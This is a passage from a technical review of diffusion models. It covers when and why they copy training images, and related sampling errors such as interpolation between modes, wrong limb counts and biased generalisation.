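After the memorisation time, the losses on training strings and unseen valid strings differed only between about σ = 0.2 and σ = 2, which showed that copying takes place at these noise levels. Neighbouring valid strings are about 2.8 apart, so the noise in this range is comparable to the distance between them. Dodson and colleagues found that copying of photographs also arises at intermediate noise levels.

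The noise may also delay copying. Wang and colleagues trained transformers of matching size to predict the same strings one bit at a time, as language models do. These models' memorisation time was about 2.1 N^0.97 steps, or roughly 6,700 for 4,096 strings, nearly 70 times shorter than the diffusion transformer's. The researchers suggest this is because the bit-by-bit model receives the same beginnings of strings repeatedly, while a diffusion model receives every string with new noise each time. This is plausible, but the two kinds of model also differ in their loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise.

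### Removing the patterns that the network learns last

That copying comes late does not prove that the slowly learned patterns cause it. Urfin and colleagues tested this by removing those patterns. Their truncated kernel denoisers rely on the fact that the fully trained prediction for a noisy image y is a sum over the eigenvectors u_k of the Gram matrix:

prediction(y) = Σ_k (1/γ_k) (k(y)·u_k) (u_k·T).

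Here γ_k is the eigenvalue of u_k, k(y) contains the kernel values between y and every noisy training input, and T contains the training targets. Each eigenvector contributes a separate term, so one can keep only the r terms with the largest eigenvalues.

The experiments used 256 to 3,072 faces from CelebA with eight noisy versions of each, which gives up to 24,576 terms. The loss on unseen faces was lowest when the number of terms kept, r, was about equal to the number of training faces, N, provided that N was large enough. Keeping more terms lowered the training loss further but raised the loss on unseen faces. The best FID improved with more training faces up to about 2,048, with little gain beyond that.

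Urfin and colleagues penalised the sum of squared weights when they trained the U-Net on 256 faces. This penalty multiplies each term of a kernel prediction by γ_k/(γ_k + a), where γ_k is the term's eigenvalue and a is the strength of the penalty. They set a to the N-th largest eigenvalue, so the N-th term keeps half its size, a term with an eigenvalue 100 times larger keeps 99%, and one with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller keeps 1%. Because the kernel of a real network changes during training, they recomputed the eigenvalue at regular intervals for each noise level.

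With this penalty, the share of copies stayed at zero for 10,000 steps, compared with about half without it. The loss on unseen faces stayed near its lowest value with the penalty and rose sharply without it. Because sampling started from the training noises, a rate of zero is a strong result.

This is the best evidence that the small eigenvalues cause copying in a real network, but it has gaps. The experiment compares one penalty strength with no penalty, so it does not show that the N-th eigenvalue is the right place for the cut. An ordinary weight penalty of similar strength might work as well. A good loss on unseen faces also does not guarantee good images, and 256 faces is below the number at which the U-Nets of Bonnaire et al. produced good samples before they began copying. The method would also be impractical on a large scale. With 50,000 images and eight noise samples each, the Gram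 matrix would have 400,000 rows, and the penalty requires its eigenvalues repeatedly.

### Does early stopping explain the absence of copying at scale?

Marion and Wu argue that the question of why large diffusion models do not copy their training data is "largely resolved", because practical training runs end long before memorisation begins. They want researchers to study what a network learns before that point instead.

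The proportionality has strong support across U-Nets and transformers, across faces, small photographs, text and bit strings, and across networks from 1 million to half a billion parameters. Marion and Wu also report that they had trouble finding a setting in which a model generated reasonable images and later copied training images within a feasible training run, and that copying never appeared with large datasets.

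How close a practical run comes to copying its training data depends on the training recipe. A standard run on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 passes through the data about 2,000 times. In the face experiments, copying began after about 300 steps per training image, which at 512 images per step is about 150,000 passes, or about 75 times as many. The parity transformers, trained with Adam, began to copy after roughly 10,000 passes, five times as many as the standard run. These comparisons are only rough guides, because neither experiment used the same data and network as the standard run. Gu and colleagues tested this directly and found no copies after a standard run on the full dataset.

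Marion and Wu acknowledge that their findings may not all carry over to larger models and datasets. Double descent, for example, did not carry over to ImageNet. They varied the training procedure for a single family of networks on 32×32 images, and left out architecture because it is hard to compare fairly. Their usual measures of quality also cannot separate novelty from fidelity, so the evidence for their claim is the test loss and the number of copies. That claim is about why the samples are new and does not address their quality.

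An average memorisation time for a whole dataset can also hide large differences between images. Web datasets contain many duplicates, and each copy increases an image's share of the loss. An image that appears 100 times among 10 million has the same weight as a single image among 100,000, so the network should store it about 100 times sooner than an image that appears once. This would fit the evidence that Stable Diffusion reproduces some training images even though most of its output is new.

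Training time may also not be the only thing that limits copying at that scale. The networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments had between about 1,500 and 240,000 parameters per training image, whereas a model with a few billion parameters trained on a few billion images has about one. Its dataset may therefore be large enough that Bonnaire et al. would expect no copying however long it trains. If so, stopping earlier or later would make little difference to how much it copies.

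## How the network's errors show in the generated samples

A trained denoiser D differs from the empirical optimal denoiser D* by some error e = D − D*, and the reverse process carries this error into the finished sample. Most errors made early in sampling fade. Suppose the noise is already low enough for D* to return one training image xᵢ, and let u = y − xᵢ be the sample's displacement from that image. The sampling equation becomes du/dσ = (u − e)/σ. Between a noise level s and a lower level σ, its solution is

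u(σ) = (σ/s)·u(s) + σ ∫ e(r) r⁻² dr,

where the integral runs from r = σ to r = s. A constant error e that acts only between σ = 1 and σ = 0.5 adds just 0.01e to the displacement at σ = 0.01. The same error acting all the way down moves the finished sample by e. Errors at higher noise therefore matter mainly when they send the path towards a different part of the data, while errors at low noise remain in the picture.

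### Ridges in the training data

An error late in sampling can push a sample along the surface on which the data lie, which may give a new image, or off it, which gives an image unlike any of the data. *Diffusion Model's Generalization Can Be Characterized by Inductive Biases* (He, Qiu and Tao, 2026) defines such a surface, called a log-density ridge, from the training set alone.

He and colleagues define a ridge of log p(y; σ), the log density of the noisy training images, by analogy with a mountain ridge, where the ground falls away on both sides whatever it does along the crest. At each point they order the eigenvectors of the log density's matrix of second derivatives from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. A point lies on the d*-dimensional ridge if the score has no component along the last d − d* eigenvectors and the log density curves downwards along all of them by at least c/σ²,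 with c between ½ and 1. The Jacobian of D* equals the identity plus σ² times this matrix, so the directions across the ridge are the patterns that D* shrinks by at least half.

For two training points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in the plane, the optimal denoiser is D*(y) = (tanh(y₁/σ²), 0). The vertical component of the score is −y₂/σ², which is zero only when y₂ = 0, so the ridge is the whole horizontal axis. For training points at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 5), the ridge bends, and a trained network's samples follow the bend.

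In their analysis of a random sampler, samples first reach the neighbourhood of the ridge, then move closer to it, and meanwhile slide along it towards a training point. Let σ_min be the noise level at which sampling stops, and split the error into e⊥ across the ridge and e∥ along it. At low noise and up to constant factors, the mean squared distance from the ridge is at most

d·σ_min²ᶜ + σ_min²ᶜ ∫ E‖e⊥‖² σ⁻¹⁻²ᶜ dσ,

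and the mean squared displacement from the nearby training point along the ridge is at most

d·σ_min + σ_min ∫ E‖e∥‖² σ⁻² dσ.

For a constant error, both integral terms are roughly the square of that error, as the formula for u suggests. Both terms are upper limits, so they show that a small error across the ridge keeps samples close to it, but not that an error along the ridge produces new samples.

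The guarantee that samples reach the ridge is weak for models that generalise. Its bound on the failure probability includes the square root of one eighth of ∫ E‖e‖² σ⁻³ dσ. The clipped denoiser on the two-point data, which is used from σ = 0.5 downwards and leaves half of all samples in the gap, has E‖e‖² ≈ σ²/2. If sampling stops at σ = 0.002, this term allows a failure probability of up to 0.59. With three independent gaps of this kind the term exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Photographs have far more than three such gaps, so the evidence that samples from realistic models approach a ridge is experimental.

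### Too few features and too little training

He and colleagues also trace the two errors back to the network. Their denoiser has p fixed random features, and gradient descent changes only its output weights. In each direction, the error is at most the sum of an architecture term, which remains after unlimited training, and an optimisation term, which shrinks as the number of steps k grows.

The two-point data in the plane make both terms explicit. Across the ridge, the right output is zero for every input. Output weights of zero achieve this exactly, so the architecture term vanishes. The optimisation term is

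Σᵢ λᵢ (1 − 2ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (a·vᵢ)²,

where η is the step size, a contains the starting weights for the vertical coordinate, and λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the features' correlation matrix. If 2ηλᵢ is 0.5, ten steps cut that part of the error to about a millionth. If it is 0.001, 98% remains. Starting weights that happen to lie along slow eigenvectors can therefore keep samples off the ridge for a long time, and weights that start at zero never cause the problem.

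The network has to reproduce tanh(y₁/σ²) along the ridge, and this function becomes a jump at low noise. A finite number of random features cannot reproduce it exactly, so the architecture term is positive however long training lasts. As p grows, this term shrinks and the samples move closer to the two training points. Unfinished training also adds to the error along the ridge, so limited width is not the only cause of spread there.

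The weighting of noise levels in the loss also has a large effect. With training points at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), He and colleagues compared losses equivalent to an unweighted squared error on the score, on the noise and on the clean data point. With all three, samples stayed close to the horizontal axis. Training on the score gathered them near the two points, training on the clean point spread them along the line between, and training on the noise gave an intermediate result. The clean-point loss gives little weight to errors at low noise, which are the errors that survive into the sample. By contrast, in Wu and colleagues' step-size theory, a score-trained network has the most trouble settling near D*. That theory concerns steps too large for the network to settle, whereas He and colleagues analyse steps small enough for training to converge.

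Another test of the account used images of the handwritten digits 4 and 8, each compressed to 32 numbers. Averaged over 200 sampling runs, the distance to the ridge fell and then levelled off after about 900 steps, while movement along the ridge died out only near the end. This fits the theory, but closeness to the ridge cannot distinguish new samples from copies, because the training points also lie on or very near the ridge.

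### Samples between modes

The ridge between two training points is the same whether or not the true distribution has any density there. If it has none, a sample in the gap is an error. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) defines a hallucination as a sample where the true density is zero or negligible, and studies hallucinations that lie between modes, the separate peaks of the data distribution.

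The simplest data came from three bell curves centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Halfway between neighbouring peaks, the density is about 4 × 10⁻²² of its maximum, yet a network trained on 50,000 draws put some of its 100 million samples there. The share of these samples fell with more training data and more sampling steps, and it was much lower between peaks two units apart than between peaks one unit apart. On a square grid of 25 peaks, stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

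Aithal and colleagues attribute the errors in the samples to score smoothing. At σ = 0.05, the slope of the exact denoiser halfway between two of these peaks is about 25, and the network learns a gentler transition. The explanation works well for this example, where the true score is known and its difference from the learned score is visible.

Mode interpolation explains the errors in their images less well. Each 64×64 training picture had three columns, with a triangle in the first, a square in the second and a pentagon in the third, each present with probability one half. The trained model sometimes drew the same shape twice. By their definition, mode interpolation produces a weighted average of two real examples, but no such average has a triangle in the square's column, because no training picture has one there. A denoiser that is local and translation equivariant would make this mistake,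 since it can place a training patch anywhere in the image.

They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and some generated hands had extra or missing fingers. To detect such samples, they measured how much the network's estimate of the clean image varied over the last sampling steps. On the artificial data, discarding samples with high variance removed over 95% of hallucinations and kept 96% of the valid samples. But the measure depends on the sampler. With the clipped denoiser and deterministic sampling, a sample in the gap does not move, so its estimate would not vary and the measure would miss it.

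Later work has focused on reducing such samples. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) builds on the smoothing explanation and uses the curvature of the log density to sharpen the score between modes. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that some samples between modes are desirable, such as new combinations of attributes. Sharpening everywhere would remove these too. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) separates hallucinated samples from valid ones, which it divides into memorised and generalised.

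*Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) finds that the standard deterministic sampler, DDIM, leaves more samples between modes than its random counterpart, DDPM. Fresh noise can move a sample out of the region around the midpoint, and even a little added noise helps. This benefit should depend on the learned denoiser, because a small push carries a sample out of the gap only if the denoiser's slope there is above one. With the smoothed score that Farghly and colleagues studied, correction steps with added noise would leave more of the two-point samples in the gap than the deterministic sampler does.

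### Trousers with three legs

Generated images have a familiar fault, which is the wrong number of limbs. The models that Kamb and Ganguli trained on FashionMNIST generated trousers with too many or too few legs, tops with the wrong number of sleeves, and shoes with more than one toe. Their local formula produces the same errors, so it can be used to find the cause.

Late in sampling, the formula uses such small patches that it determines whether each part of the picture becomes a leg without information about how many legs there are elsewhere. For example, if three places each became a leg independently with probability two thirds, exactly two would do so only 44% of the time. Generated samples have the right number of legs more often than independent choices would give, because larger patches have already fixed part of the layout at higher noise.

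The mechanism fits Hu and colleagues' experiment, in which handwritten digits needed a view of the whole image only between σ = 0.25 and σ = 1. The patches in Kamb and Ganguli's networks shrink below five pixels within that range, at about σ = 0.5. Kamb and Ganguli show matching examples of faulty garments but do not report how often the formula and the network agree on the number of limbs.

Local denoising could also account for extra fingers, which Aithal and colleagues attribute to interpolation between modes. Interpolation would give a faint finger, because it averages a hand that has a finger in some position with one that has none, whereas a local denoiser would give a sharp finger in the wrong place.

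### Which training images a model copies first

When a model copies training images, it copies some more than others, and two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about which it copies first.

Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, find that copying is strongest where training images are sparse. Their theory treats the trained model as a smoothed version of the training set, with each image spread over a fixed radius. If p is the probability that a fresh image falls within that radius of a given point, then Np of the N training images are expected there. In the limit of many dimensions, with N growing exponentially in the dimension, the model interpolates where Np becomes large and reproduces isolated images where Np vanishes. One model can therefore copy in some regions and generalise in others. The fixed radius is an assumption, since D* copies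 everywhere once the noise is gone.

U-Nets were trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and each training image's sparsity was measured as the average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. For the generated samples that landed nearest to each image, log(d₂/d₁) was averaged, where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from a sample to its nearest and second-nearest training images. The value is large when a sample is much closer to one training image than to any other. This average rose steadily with sparsity, but stayed nearly flat when unseen photographs replaced the generated samples. The effect weakened as the training set grew. Aeroplanes and ships, which often share a plain blue background, were copied less than cars and trucks.

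Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, find that diffusion models reproduce typical training examples first. Their training set held 20,000 distinct strings of 16 symbols, out of 6.4 billion allowed by a four-level grammar in which each symbol can expand in four ways. At one level some expansions were more common than others, with probabilities of about 70%, 18%, 8% and 4% in several runs. They drew 100,000 samples at each checkpoint and recorded when each training string first appeared. Strings built from common expansions appeared earlier. Duplicates cannot explain this, so removing duplicates from a dataset does not protect its typical examples from being memorized.

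The order was the same for faces in CelebA, where how common each image was had been estimated from its 40 attribute labels, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". In a model trained on 10,000 images until 29.2% of its samples were copies, images with common attributes appeared first.

| | Merger and Goldt | Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10 and CelebA | Grammar strings and CelebA |
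| An unusual example is | far from other images in pixel values | made of rare expansions or attributes |
| Measure of copying | how closely nearby samples match one training image | training time at which the example first appears |
| Copied most, or first | isolated images | typical examples |

Much of the conflict comes from using different measures. Suppose 1,000 samples land nearest to a typical portrait and 5% are copies, while ten land nearest to an unusual one and half are copies. The typical portrait has 50 copies and the unusual one has five, so a copy of the typical portrait will probably appear first. The unusual portrait still scores higher on average closeness. A model can therefore copy typical images earlier in training, yet be less likely to produce something new when it generates a sample in a sparse region.

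Comparing a sample's distances to its two nearest images also favours isolated images. Under the one-third rule, a sample counts as a copy if it is within 2 units of the nearest image when the second-nearest is 6 units away, but within 4 units when the second-nearest is 12 units away. An equally imperfect copy is therefore more likely to count in a sparse region. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used the same kind of rule on CelebA and still found copies of typical faces first, which strengthens their result.

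Merger and Goldt divided CelebA by whether the person wears a hat and found that the portraits with hats were more varied and copied more. This seems to conflict with the attribute-based result, which predicts that these portraits appear later if hats make a portrait less typical. Both results could be true of the same model, but nobody has applied both measures to the same checkpoints.

Before copying begins, the models of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also repeat fragments of training strings. To separate this from chance, they compare P, the share of generated fragments that occur in the training set, with F, the share expected from fair sampling:

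λ = (P − F)/(1 − F).

If 30% of the fragments occur in the training set and fair sampling would give 20%, λ is 0.125. This excess rose before the models copied any whole string, and it rose first for common fragments. The models then overproduced common features, which the paper compares to the blandness that people call "slop". On CelebA, the attributes of generated faces also became more typical after FID had stopped improving and before copying was widespread. In the grammar experiments, the test loss usually began to rise before the models overproduced common features, so stopping training when the test loss was lowest would mostly have avoided the problem.

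### A lean towards the training set without copies

Individual training images can still influence a model's samples when training stops at the minimum of the test loss. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained 15 U-Nets, each on a different set of 1,024 greyscale CelebA faces at 32×32 pixels. For each of the 105 pairs of networks, they generated images from the same noise and measured the cosine distance between them.

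The two images of a pair were most alike at about epoch 620. After that they became less alike, while the test loss kept falling until about epoch 1,333. Near that minimum, many pairs showed visibly different faces, and in some pairs each face had features of the nearest image in its own network's training set. The one-third rule flagged fewer than one sample in a thousand as a copy at every checkpoint, so the models generalised by the usual standards.

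Growing disagreement alone does not prove a pull towards the training data, since two networks that learn more fine detail could also place that detail differently. For a more convincing test, Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared the denoisers directly, giving both networks of a pair the same noisy image, which was either new to both or from one network's training set. Early in training, the networks disagreed equally in the two cases. After the point of greatest similarity, the amount of disagreement differed between the cases, so the networks responded differently to their own training images than to new ones.

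They then used strings from a four-level grammar, for which an algorithm computes the exact best denoiser. They could also compute denoisers that ignore the longest-range levels of the grammar. With 5,000 training strings, a transformer came closest to the denoiser that ignores two levels, with 12,000 to the one that ignores one level, and with 70,000 to the exact denoiser. Once a network had learned the levels its data could support, it filled in the next level partly from individual training strings. Its error against the exact denoiser still fell, but the bias grew. With 70,000 strings the bias was negligible.

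One experiment tested the bias directly by adding noise to a string, denoising it and measuring how much of the original returned. At the checkpoint with the least bias, the network recovered training strings and new strings equally well. When the test loss reached its minimum, the network recovered both better than before, but it recovered training strings more often than new ones.

Samples can lean toward the training set even without a neural network. Garnier-Brun and colleagues built a distribution that places probability around each training string and divides it by a constant for every symbol that differs. With the constant that gave the lowest test loss, the distribution produced strings closer to the training set than fresh strings from the grammar are. With limited data, extra probability near the known examples can improve the average prediction, so minimising test loss and sampling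 without bias are different goals.

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, looked for a similar lean in standard image models, including the EDM2 networks trained on ImageNet. They measured the relative gap between denoising errors on training and unseen images,

G(σ) = [L_unseen(σ) − L_train(σ)]/L_train(σ),

using 8,192 images at each of 64 noise levels. The gap was concentrated at intermediate noise, where Dodson and colleagues had located copying. It grew with training time and model size, and it was larger for the small CIFAR datasets than for ImageNet. Dividing CIFAR-10 into more classes and giving the network the class of each image also widened it, since each class then has fewer examples. Forcing the ImageNet model to denoise small overlapping windows instead of whole images shrank it sharply. That fits the idea that long-range structure is what a network tends to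 learn from single images.

A half-finished sample has no correct answer to compare with, so the network's errors during sampling cannot be measured as they are on noisy training images. Kaiser and Kollmann instead passed the network's estimates at intermediate sampling steps through DINOv2, an image-recognition network. They measured the estimates' average similarity to the 20 nearest training images of the same class and subtracted the same average for unseen images. The difference was positive and grew with training time and model size, while similarity to the unseen images did not fall. Larger and longer-trained models thus produced estimates closer to real images in general, and especially to their own training images.

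The size of this difference depends on how the two reference sets are built, because a larger set contains closer neighbours. But the sets stay the same during training, so their construction cannot explain why the difference grows. Kaiser and Kollmann leave open whether the difference predicts copying in finished samples or the leakage of private images.
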